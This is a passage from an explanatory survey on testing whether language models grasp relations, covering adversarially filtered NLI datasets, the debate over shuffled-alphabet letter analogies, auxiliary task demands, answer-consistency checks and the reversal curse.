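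The scores on Adversarial NLI show the same effect. BERT scored 0% on the first round, by design, while RoBERTa scored 47.6% after the same training. On the second round, which the workers wrote against RoBERTa, a RoBERTa model scored 19.3% and a BERT model with nearly the same training scored 32.6%, where guessing would give 33%. Yet the RoBERTa model scored higher on MNLI, with 90.9% to BERT's 86.3%.

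Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the objection more thoroughly. They adapted WinoGrande's filter, ran it on four datasets with each of 18 models in turn, and scored all 18 models on the items that remained. Stronger filters generally made the tests harder for every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% on what the strongest filter left. The models' ranking changed with the choice of filter, and nearly every model dropped several places when the filter used its own base model. Part of this instability may be noise, because all the models' MNLI scores were between 35% and 45% after the strongest filters, so a few items could change the order.

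Filtering also selected items on which people disagreed. Five people had labelled each item in MNLI and SNLI, and they agreed less on the items that the stronger filters kept. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these items were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. As a toy example of ambiguity, Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but some officials have argued that a burrito is a sandwich.

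The problem is likely to grow as models improve. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) examined 40 MNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong and found some room for interpretation in every one. For one item, 31 of 100 people had chosen the same answer as the model. A test made only from that model's errors on MNLI would consist largely of arguable items.

Having people check the items helps with this, but not completely. When a linguist examined 500 items from each round of Adversarial NLI, only 3% to 4% were ambiguous or had a debatable answer. That can't explain scores of around 20%, though it would matter when comparing two systems that both score above 95%. Checking also doesn't prevent unfair rankings, because a valid item can still exploit a weakness peculiar to one model. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different models to reduce that bias,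 and they advise against judging a test's difficulty by the scores of the model used to make it.

Testers can also count the attempts that fail to fool a model. In Adversarial NLI, BERT made confirmed errors on 18.3% of the hypotheses in the first round, and RoBERTa models made them on 8.1% and 8.6% in the second and third. These rates include the items the models got right, so they are a fairer measure than a test made only of errors. They still depend on the skill of the writers and the difficulty of the passages. For example, the third round used more varied texts, and the rate on its Wikipedia passages alone was 6.9%. Bowman and Dahl suggest similar contests to compare how hard it is to write valid adversarial items against each of several systems.

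A test made from an old model's errors also goes out of date. Repeated rounds address this by targeting what the latest model still gets wrong. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) took this to 20 rounds, by which point the workers were writing hypotheses such as "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts". But if every round uses the same kind of model, the items will keep reflecting that kind of model's weaknesses.

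### What training on adversarial items teaches

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 items with the same patterns as HANS to BERT's training data, and its score on HANS rose to about 100%. BERT could have memorised the patterns, so they retrained it several times, leaving out six of the 30 patterns each time. The table shows its accuracy on some of the patterns left out.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Follows? | MNLI training only | Other HANS patterns added |
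|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | no | 0% | 100% |
| The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | no | 22% | 98% |
| The president remembered that the actors performed. | The actors performed. | yes | 99% | 43% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | no | 0% | 0% |
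| The authors were supported by the tourists. | The tourists supported the authors. | yes | 100% | 0% |

The first row looks like real progress. The next two suggest that BERT had mostly become more likely to reject hypotheses that restate what someone said or remembered, because its gain on "said" came with a large loss on "remembered". In the last two rows, it seems to have learned a new rival rule. BERT rejected valid hypotheses about passive sentences when the only passive items added were invalid, and it accepted invalid ones when the only passive items added were valid.

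The training did help with some sentences unlike those in HANS. A separate set of items tested comparisons, such as whether "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" entails the same sentence with the animals swapped. On items where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, BERT's score rose from 28% to 73% for short items but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

Training on Adversarial NLI also had uneven effects. Nie and colleagues added it to RoBERTa's training data and ran the model on a separate set of stress tests. Its score on reasoning about numbers rose from 62.1% to 80.6%, but its score on items with misleading word overlap stayed at about 67%. Many items from the first two rounds involved numbers, so the model may have improved mainly on the kinds of reasoning that the workers' items covered.

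In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a fairer comparison by randomly assigning workers to write questions with or without a live model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on varied tests from other sources. This may be because the models learned what adversarial questions tend to look like, though they may also have been trained on fewer ordinary ones.

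Training a model to stop using a shortcut doesn't necessarily teach it the relation. *UNMASK* (2026) finds shortcuts in training data automatically and trains the model to discount them. BERT's score on the HANS items where word overlap gives the wrong answer rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, with large differences between runs. A model that had stopped using word overlap and learned nothing else would score about 50% by guessing.

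### How newer models do

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models on MNLI and Adversarial NLI. They also removed all the nouns from the items and calculated how much of each model's lead over guessing remained. For example, if guessing gives 33%, a model that falls from 83% to 58% keeps half of its lead. The table shows six of the models.

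| Model | MNLI | Adversarial NLI | Lead kept without nouns, MNLI | Lead kept without nouns, Adversarial NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 77.9% | 43% | 38% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% | 56% | 26% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 63.6% | 36% | 23% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 61.6% | 70% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% | 49% | 25% |

Only Grok reasoned before answering, so the other models' scores probably understate what they can do. Grok was also the only model that scored higher on Adversarial NLI than on MNLI, though it answered just 400 items from each task.

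The last two columns are evidence for adversarial writing. The workers were trying to fool BERT and RoBERTa, but they also seem to have removed cues that models still use seven years later. Alternatively, models might do well on damaged MNLI items because they have memorised them. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new items that no model could have seen, and 14 volunteers checked the answers. When the nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their lead on new items in MNLI's style than on new items written to avoid MNLI's best-known cues. Nobody had selected the latter items for fooling a model, so writing carefully to avoid known cues can achieve some of the same effect without the unfairness.

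People score 94% on WinoGrande, and the best system in 2019 scored 79.1%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* later reported a system at 91.2% but didn't treat that score as evidence of much common sense. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4 and 83.7% for Gemma 2 27B. The filter removed items that RoBERTa's vectors made easy in 2019, so a later system could have improved by learning the relations or by finding cues that RoBERTa had missed.

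## If a model fails an altered problem, does it lack the relation?

An altered problem keeps the relation in a familiar problem but changes its surface or conventions. For example, a tester can shuffle the alphabet and ask which letter now comes after k. Many papers call this a counterfactual task. A model that has only memorised the familiar version should fail the altered one. But a model that has learned the relation may also fail if the change makes the problem harder in some other way. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about which of these two reasons accounts for the failure of OpenAI's GPT models on a set of letter puzzles.

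### Puzzles made of letters

If abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become? Most people answer ijkm, because the last letter of abcd moved one place along the alphabet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced these letter-string analogies in the 1980s. They have the same form as verbal analogies, but solving them requires little knowledge beyond the alphabet.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They used six kinds of change:

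| Kind of change | Example | What the solver must know about the alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | abcd → abcde | The next letter |
| Successor | abcd → abce | The next letter |
| Predecessor | bcde → acde | The previous letter |
| Remove a repeated letter | abbcde → abcde | Nothing |
| Fix the sequence | abcwe → abcde | Which letter belongs in the gap |
| Sort | adcbe → abcde | The order of the letters given |

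In some puzzles, the solver also had to apply the change to something that looked different, such as iijjkkll or the words "cold, cool, warm" (where the last word should become "hot"). GPT-3 scored higher than the students on average, and its scores across puzzle types correlated with theirs at 0.70.

Webb and colleagues also invented digit matrices, grid puzzles like those in RAVEN but with numbers instead of shapes. If the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 blank, the answer is 6. GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 40 students, both when it wrote its own answer and when it chose from a list, although the best student got everything right. It also did well on verbal analogies and on analogies between short stories. Webb and colleagues concluded that models like GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve analogy problems they hadn't trained on.

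The letter puzzles were the least secure part of this result, even in their unaltered form. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated three of the experiments with Mixtral-8x7B, a model with public weights. They confirmed the main effects for digit matrices and stories, but Mixtral didn't beat people on the letter puzzles.

### Shuffled alphabets

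Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have learned from similar letter-string puzzles, since websites discuss them. They shuffled the alphabet to begin x y l k w b f z t n j r q a and widened the step from one letter to two. In this version, xylk becomes xylb, and the solver has to turn tnjr into tnja.

With both changes, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds of puzzle. It stayed close to its original level on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting. Hodel and West point out that these two don't require producing a new letter. A group of 121 students at the University of Washington did well on every version.

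Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, altered the alphabet more gradually. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, made seven alphabets of each type, and also used alphabets of non-letter symbols. More than 130 people recruited online got 75.3% of the puzzles right across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one. GPT-3 got 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People's scores barely changed as the alphabet became less familiar, while the models' scores fell when letters were moved and fell sharply again with symbols.

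A model might fail an altered problem because it doesn't understand what a shuffled alphabet is. To check, Lewis and Mitchell used a method from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which compared ordinary and altered versions of a range of tasks. They showed each model an alphabet and asked for the letter after or before a given one. In every type of alphabet, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly at least 99% of the time and the previous letter at least 93% of the time. But when only two letters had moved, GPT-3.5 named the previous letter correctly in 49% of the cases that involved a moved letter, compared with 92% when ten had moved. It may have relied on the ordinary alphabet when the new one looked almost the same.

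Hodel and West used a lower standard for their own check. They tested GPT-3 on the shuffled alphabet with the original step of one letter, and concluded that it could handle the new alphabet because it kept at least 30% of its original score on every kind of puzzle except predecessor. But a model that keeps only a third of its score has trouble with the new alphabet.

Scoring below the human groups in these studies doesn't show that a model lacks the relation. As Hodel and West argue, adults outscore children on reasoning tests, but nobody concludes that children can't reason. The students' steady scores show that the altered puzzles weren't much harder for people, but the alterations may still have added something that is hard for a language model. Webb and colleagues later based their reply on this possibility.

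### Children and symbols

*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) used shorter puzzles suitable for children aged seven to nine, such as "If ab becomes ac, what does gh become?" It repeated the puzzles in the Greek alphabet and in an ordered list of symbols.

| Solver | Ordinary alphabet | Greek alphabet | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
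| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Three of the four models scored higher than the children on the ordinary alphabet, and all four scored lower on the symbols. Comparing scores within each row is more informative than comparing them between rows, because it doesn't depend on how good the children were at puzzles in general.

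Stevenson and colleagues then tested each rule separately. The models could easily repeat a letter or symbol in any of the three alphabets, but with symbols they had trouble moving one place back or two places forward. Hodel and West similarly found that GPT-3 could remove a repeated letter in a shuffled alphabet but couldn't find the next letter. In both studies, the models had trouble using an unfamiliar order rather than handling unfamiliar characters.

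But the models could write at most ten tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, so they had no room to work through a puzzle in writing. These scores show what the models could do without written reasoning.

### Digit matrices and stories

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) also altered two of the other tests in a longer paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They changed the digit matrices in two ways, moving the blank from the bottom right corner to a random cell and replacing the digits with symbols.

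| Solver | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Replacing numbers with symbols made almost no difference to the models' average scores. But the symbol version left out sequences like 2 3 4, because symbols have no natural order, and Webb and colleagues had found those problems harder. Leaving them out may have raised the symbol average enough to hide a small loss. When Lewis and Mitchell compared the two versions by number of rules, the models did slightly worse with symbols only on the logic problems. So the models could apply some relations to unfamiliar material, as long as they didn't need to follow an order in it.

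Moving the blank cut both models' scores by about 33 percentage points. The order of the text is a likelier cause than trouble finding the blank. When the blank comes last, the answer is the next thing in the text, which is what language models are trained to predict. When it comes earlier, the model has to go back to it after reading the rest of the grid. A tester could check this explanation by asking the model to copy out the whole grid with the blank filled in, so that the answer again follows the cells before it. Trouble finding the blank can't be the only reason for the drop, because in a separate check with the blank in each of the nine cells, GPT-4 located it every time and GPT-3.5 six times, yet their scores on the matrices were almost identical.

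For the story analogies, Lewis and Mitchell used 18 problems that psychologists had written in the 1990s. In one, a mule sees some pears that look rotten and wants to find out whether they are, but can't reach them. In the analogous story, a girl thinks some records look bad and wants to buy them to find out, but can't afford them. In the wrong answer, the events are similar but their causes differ. The same girl wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides that they are probably boring.

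GPT-4 chose the correct story 18 times out of 18 when it came first and 13 times out of 18 when it came second. People got 78% right in either order. GPT-4's sensitivity to order is a fault, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 failed to detect the causal relation. A model that always chose the first story would have scored zero when the correct one came second. Averaged over both orders, GPT-4 got 86%, higher than the human score.

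Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the correct stories often matched the original sentence by sentence, so they reworded the correct stories. GPT-4's score fell from 86% to 72%, and people's from 78% to 70%. Both may have used the similar wording as a shortcut. GPT-4's fall was larger, but it amounts to five answers out of 36, and Lewis and Mitchell say 18 stories are too few to be sure of the difference.

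### Does the puzzle require counting?

*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025) offers another explanation for the failures on shuffled alphabets. It argues that the solver has to count along the new alphabet to find each letter's position, and that language models are known to be bad at counting. If so, a model that can count reliably should solve the puzzles.

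They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer programs. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), a preprint of the same paper, gives a worked example. In the alphabet that Hodel and West used, qahv becomes qahm, and the solver has to change kwbf in the same way. GPT-4 wrote a program to look up the letters' positions. Counting from zero, they were 12, 13, 14, 15 before the change and 12, 13, 14, 17 after it. GPT-4 concluded that the last letter had moved two places, wrote more code to move f two places, and answered kwbt, which is correct. Nobody had told it to run a program or look at positions.

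Without code, GPT-4 got 21.7% of the puzzles right. With code, it scored about as well as the 196 people who took the test. In the preprint, GPT-4 without code had to give only its answer, while the version with code could reason at length, so the reasoning alone might have explained the improvement. The 2025 paper tested this with two controls. Webb and colleagues told the version with code not to run any, and its score dropped to 22.5%. They also let GPT-4 without code reason in words before answering, which raised its score a little but left it well below people's.

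In the preprint, GPT-4 with code got nine of ten "extend the sequence" puzzles wrong when the step was two letters. In those nine, it assumed the step was one letter instead of using code to measure it in the example. In the tenth, it measured the step and got the answer right. This is what one would expect if counting was the obstacle.

But Webb's human participants averaged only 51.5% on puzzles with a step of two letters. In the preprint, GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 puzzles with a step of one and 30 of 60 with a step of two. Even running programs, it failed all 20 puzzles in which it had to fix a sequence.

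### Is counting part of the puzzle?

Lewis and Mitchell replied to the preprint in their longer paper. They argued that a solver only needs to understand "next" and "previous" and apply them to the order given, which is what the alteration was meant to test. It doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter of the shuffled alphabet. They also pointed out that Hofstadter and Mitchell had designed the puzzles so that arithmetic would "play no role". In Lewis and Mitchell's view, a program that turns the letters into 5 6 7 8 → 5 6 7 9 replaces the unfamiliar puzzle with a familiar one about numbers.

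Webb and colleagues accept that people don't write code to solve such puzzles. But they note that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 did the conversion itself.

Lewis and Mitchell are right that a step of one letter doesn't require counting. GPT-4 had also passed their check, so it could name the next letter. But solving the puzzle takes more than that. The solver must first recognise the step in the example, by noticing that the new letter comes right after the old one, and then apply the same step to another letter. Naming the next letter tests only the second part. Suppose a model recognises the step with probability p and applies it correctly with probability q. If it never gets the answer by luck, it solves a share

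p × q

of the puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell measured something like q and found that it was at least 0.99 for the next letter. Webb and colleagues measured something closer to p, by asking GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet. It was right only 10.8% of the time. Multiplying the two gives about 11%, so a model can pass the check almost perfectly and still fail most of the puzzles.

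The product is only a rough guide because these figures come from different alphabets and different versions of GPT-4. Asking for a distance as a number may also understate p, because a model could recognise a step but be unable to state its size. But the calculation shows why both groups could report sound results and draw opposite conclusions.

It also shows that they were partly arguing about different relations. One is "the second pair changes in the same way as the first". GPT-4 could often apply that relation once it had the letters' positions, so it probably wasn't limited to repeating answers from its training data. The other is "comes next in this alphabet". Knowing that relation includes recognising when two letters stand in it, so Webb and colleagues can't attribute the whole failure to an unrelated skill. Without code, GPT-4 only partly grasped "next" in a new alphabet, since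 it could produce the next letter but often couldn't use the relation to solve a puzzle.

The distinction between counting and reasoning failures matters less to someone who has to rely on the model. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Large language models still lack general reasoning skills*, Lewis argues that models will regularly encounter situations unlike their training data. If a model fails in those situations, the user gets a wrong answer either way. Knowing the cause still helps in choosing a remedy, since a tool for running programs can fix a counting problem.

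### Newer models on the same puzzles

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five newer models the shuffled-alphabet puzzles that Webb and colleagues had used, with 600 puzzles for each step size.

| Model | Step of one letter | Step of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
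| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

The GPT-5.4 result settles one part of the dispute by showing that a shuffled alphabet is no longer a barrier to language models in general. Stronger models now exist, so these scores don't mark the current limit. GPT-5.4 got nearly twice the 51.5% that people scored with a step of two letters. Few would conclude from that score that those people hadn't learned what "next" means, and the same caution should apply to GLM-5.3's 29.50%.

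The ranking of the models is less certain. Long and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at three levels of reasoning effort but used the default settings for the others, so the models didn't get equal amounts of computation. With a step of one letter, GPT-5.4 scored 89.33% at low effort, slightly below Kimi-K3. The study also used only one alphabet, and the puzzles have been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on some of them. Webb and colleagues checked for this in 2024 by giving GPT-4 with code a second alphabet, and its score hardly changed. That check would be easy to repeat with a new alphabet.

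Scores also varied widely between kinds of puzzle, which the averages don't show. Qwen fixed only 3% of the broken sequences with a step of two letters, but its overall average implies about 75% on the other five kinds. GLM-5.3 fixed 7% and Kimi-K3 48%. GPT-4 with code had failed on the same kind of puzzle, and the answer key may be part of the reason.

### When another answer is also right

Letter puzzles rarely have only one defensible answer. If abcd becomes abce, a solver could decide the rule is "replace the last letter with e" and turn ijkl into ijke. Few people do this, but it fits the example. The sorting puzzles are also ambiguous. In Hodel and West's alphabet, xklyw becomes xylkw, and the solver has to change hrqaj. The expected answer is jrqah, which puts all the letters in order. But the example also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives haqrj.

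In the preprint, 23 of the 50 errors by GPT-4 with code followed a valid alternative rule like this. Counting these as correct would have raised its score from 58% to about 78%. Sixteen of the 23 were among its 20 failures on puzzles that required fixing a sequence. Long and colleagues accepted only exact matches with the key, so we would need to see Qwen's answers to tell whether it got 3% because it couldn't fix a sequence or because it consistently followed another rule.

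Lewis and Mitchell sorted samples of wrong answers to their puzzles by hand. About 39% of people's errors fitted an alternative rule, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. In Stevenson's simpler puzzles, the models simply copied the new letter in 5% to 21% of their answers, for example answering gc when ab becomes ac. Adults and children never did this.

A literal answer isn't evidence for or against the model having the relation, since a solver can write gc whether or not it knows the alphabet. The tester can get a more useful answer by adding a second example. If ab becomes ac and pq becomes pr, the rule "replace the last letter with c" no longer fits, and a solver who has noticed that the last letter moves forward by one will turn gh into gi.

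### Demands that have nothing to do with the relation

Psychologists distinguish between competence, what someone has learned or can do, and performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A child may know the answer but forget the question, or misunderstand what the experimenter wants. An auxiliary demand is anything a test item requires besides the relation being tested, and it can make performance worse than competence.

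Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish auxiliary demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic problem harder, but handling them is still part of arithmetic. Putting the same sum into a story means the model must also read the story. Hu and Frank predicted that auxiliary demands would hurt weak models more than strong ones, just as they seem to hurt younger children more than older ones. If so, a test with such demands exaggerates the gap in competence between a weak model and a strong one.

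Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. On Webb's digit matrices, each model either wrote its own answer or had its answer read from the probabilities it gave to a list of options. Models generally scored better when they chose from the list, and the advantage was larger for smaller models. They also followed OLMo 7B through its training. Early on, its scores improved faster when it chose from a list than when it wrote the answer.

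Guessing may explain some of this gap. A model that guesses will sometimes pick the right option from a short list but will almost never write the right digits. Weak models would therefore gain more from a list even if writing an answer required no extra ability.

Hu and Frank's grammar test avoids this problem. Each model saw pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In one version the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences, and in the other they asked it which was more correct. A guess is right half the time in both versions. Comparing the probabilities still gave better results, and the difference again tended to shrink as models got larger, although it changed little in two model families. This is better evidence that answering a question about a sentence requires something beyond knowing the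 grammar.

The wording of a question can make as much difference as its format. Stevenson and colleagues tried five ways of presenting the same letter puzzles on a small set of items. Llama 3.1 405B got 71% right with its best wording and 35% with its worst. Claude 3.5 got 88% with its best and 53% with its worst. Claude did worst with the wording that Webb and colleagues had found best for their own model. That wording put square brackets around each string, which could be confusing when the strings are made of symbols.

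### Different instructions for people and models

Comparisons between people and models are fair only if both understand the task equally well, but researchers often give them different help. In Stevenson's study, adults had a simple example with feedback and two practice puzzles. Children had an in-person demonstration, and the researchers described the unfamiliar alphabets to them as secret codes. The models had a worked example that neither the adults nor the children saw. People also saw Greek letters, while the models received names such as "alpha" and "beta".

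The amount of help may affect human scores as well. Hodel and West showed their students an extra example with the shuffled alphabet before the test, while the example Webb and colleagues gave their participants didn't use a shuffled alphabet. Hodel and West describe high scores on puzzles with a step of two letters, while Webb's participants got about half of such puzzles right. The example may not be the cause, since one group consisted of students earning course credit and the other of people recruited online. Still, "human level" on these puzzles depends on which people took the test and what they were told.

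Giving people and models identical instructions doesn't necessarily make the comparison fair. Lewis and Mitchell tried a prompt based on the instructions for their human participants, including a solved example in an altered alphabet. All the GPT models did better with the much shorter prompt from Hodel and West. Instructions that help a person can hinder a model, so it may be fairest to compare the groups' scores when each has the instructions that suit it best. The tester should choose those instructions on separate practice items, to avoid picking whichever wording happens to score highest on the test.

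### Finding out what is missing

A tester can find out whether a model lacks the relation or another skill the problem requires by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Useful controls for the letter puzzles include:

| Possible reason for failure | Control | Result that supports this reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't use the new alphabet | Ask for the next letter, and ask whether one given letter comes right after another | It fails these questions too |
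| It can't count positions | Let it run programs, then repeat the test with programs forbidden | Its score rises only when it can run them |
| It has trouble producing the answer | Offer a list of options as well | It picks the right option but can't write it |
| It has found another valid rule | Add an example that excludes the other rule | Its answer changes to the expected one |
| The wording confuses it | Present the same puzzle in several ways | Its score depends on the wording |
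| It can't carry over a change | Use changes that need no alphabet, such as repeating a letter | It fails even these |

Each control has to match what the puzzle requires. The first row includes the question of whether one letter follows another because a model may be able to name the next letter without recognising that step in an example. Claude 3.5 named neighbouring letters and symbols about equally well in all three of Stevenson's alphabets, but its puzzle score fell from 68% to 46%. A tester who had asked only about neighbours would have ruled out the alphabet as a cause too early.

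Help with an auxiliary skill can also remove part of what the test was meant to measure. If the tester numbers the letters, the solver no longer has to find the next letter in an unfamiliar order, because adding one is enough. This is the basis of Lewis and Mitchell's complaint about code. A more limited form of help would be a list of neighbours in random order, such as "t is followed by n" and "x is followed by y". The model would then have every fact it needs about the alphabet, but it would still have to work out that the example used one of those facts and apply the same relation elsewhere. If the model succeeded with this list and failed without it, that would suggest that its main problem was reading the order from the alphabet. A list of answer options may also give away the answer, as it did in RAVEN.

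An explanation that attributes a failure to an auxiliary demand should also predict where the failure will disappear. The counting explanation does this fairly well. It predicts that code will help most when the solver has to find a letter a certain number of places away, and that is where GPT-4 improved most. It also predicts that GPT-4 will go wrong when it doesn't measure the step, as it did in nine puzzles out of ten. It doesn't explain why GPT-4 with code still failed every puzzle in which it had to fix a sequence, but the alternative rules explain most of those failures. Neither explanation covers the remaining four of the 20.

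## Do the answers fit together as the relation requires?

Testers usually mark each answer against a key. They can also compare a system's answers with one another, because a relation restricts which answers can be true together. If a system answers that Peru borders Chile but that Chile doesn't border Peru, the tester can tell without looking at a map that one answer is wrong.

Logicians have names for the most common restrictions:

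| Property | What it requires | Answers that can't all be right |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | If the relation holds between a and b, it holds between b and a | Peru borders Chile: yes. Chile borders Peru: no. |
| Asymmetry | If it holds between a and b, it doesn't hold between b and a | Seven is larger than three: yes. Three is larger than seven: yes. |
| Transitivity | If it holds between a and b and between b and c, it holds between a and c | A beagle is a kind of dog: yes. A dog is a kind of animal: yes. A beagle is a kind of animal: no. |
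| Inverse | One relation holds between a and b exactly when another holds between b and a | Ann is Ben's parent: yes. Ben is Ann's child: no. |

The tester has to know which properties the relation has. "Shares a border with" is symmetric but not transitive, since France borders Germany and Germany borders Poland, but France doesn't border Poland.

Every contradiction reveals at least one wrong answer, but a lack of contradictions doesn't show that the answers are right. Suppose a system gets a share e of yes-or-no questions about borders wrong, at random. It contradicts itself on a pair of countries when exactly one of its two answers is wrong, which happens with probability

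2e(1 − e).

A system contradicts itself on 18% of the pairs if 10% of its answers are wrong, and also if 90% are wrong. If all of its answers are wrong, it never contradicts itself. A system that always confuses "larger" with "smaller" gets every question wrong but still satisfies both asymmetry and transitivity. A system that answers "no" to everything satisfies all four properties.

### The same fact in other words

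Rewording a question doesn't change whether a relation holds, so a system should give the same answer to paraphrases. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested this with ParaRel, a collection of 328 fill-in-the-blank templates for 38 relations. They started from the LAMA templates and added other wordings, such as "premiered on" for "originally aired on". For each relation, the models chose from a list of possible answers. The table gives averages over the 31 relations in which each subject has only one correct object.

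| System | Correct with the LAMA wording | Pairs of wordings that got the same answer | Correct with every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |

The first row shows that consistency alone means little, and some of BERT's answers show this too. BERT wrongly named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger with all three wordings the paper shows. But for the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, it gave Amsterdam, Madagascar or Luxembourg, depending on the wording. Madagascar came from "is native to", which people more often write about plants and animals, so some of these paraphrases may not have been quite equivalent for BERT.

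Elazar and colleagues also trained the smaller BERT to give the same answer to different wordings. With this training alone, agreement rose from 58.2% to 80.8%, but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%. When they combined it with ordinary training on filling in blanks, agreement rose only to 64.0%, and accuracy rose slightly, to 47.4%. Training for consistency alone may therefore make a model's answers agree more often but make fewer of them correct.

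Negation gives the opposite test, because the answer should change. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added "not" to the LAMA templates. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and both "Marcel Oopa died in the city of ___" and "Marcel Oopa did not die in the city of ___" with "Paris". One of the two sentences about Oopa must be false, wherever he died. On relations where many subjects can share an answer, BERT's first choice stayed the same after negation in 45% of cases.

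For most of the models and relations, the rankings of possible answers with and without "not" had a correlation above 0.85. To check whether any small change would leave the rankings this similar, Kassner and Schütze changed the person instead, for example from Einstein to Newton. This usually changed the ranking more than adding "not" did.

Part of the problem was the format. A fill-in-the-blank model predicts which word is likely, and people rarely write sentences about where someone wasn't born. Kassner and Schütze therefore trained a BERT model on an invented world, with as many negative sentences as positive ones. It still completed only about 20% of the unseen sentences correctly. But when they trained BERT to label sentences as true or false, it got every unseen sentence right. So these models could learn what "not" does to a sentence, though filling in blanks hadn't taught them. (All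 the models in both studies are now obsolete.)

### Asking the question backwards

The best-known failure of this kind involves inverses. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer who B is. They invented people with distinctive descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", and trained GPT-3 further on 30 facts that put the name first and 30 that put the description first, each in 30 wordings. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed. The table shows how well the largest GPT-3 model answered newly worded questions about the first two sets.

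| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because an answer had to match the description exactly. A model could also score zero despite some partial learning, so the researchers compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs. After learning that Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", a model asked who directed it was no more likely to give her name than someone else's.

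When the fact was in the prompt, even the smallest GPT-3 model got at least 96% of the reversed questions right. So the model could reverse a statement given in the prompt, but had trouble reversing facts stored in its weights.

This difference probably comes from how language models learn. Training adjusts the weights to make each word more probable after the words before it. A sentence that starts with Barrington's name and ends with the title therefore raises

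p(title | name),

but the reverse question depends on p(name | title), which nothing in that sentence directly raises. If the sentence is in the prompt, the model has both the name and the title available while it works out the answer, so it doesn't need to retrieve either from its weights. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training on facts in one direction alone leaves it with no preference for the right answer in the other. The prompt isn't a complete cure for very weak models, though. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) examines reversal errors that small models in the style of GPT-2 make about fathers and sons even when the prompt states the relationship.

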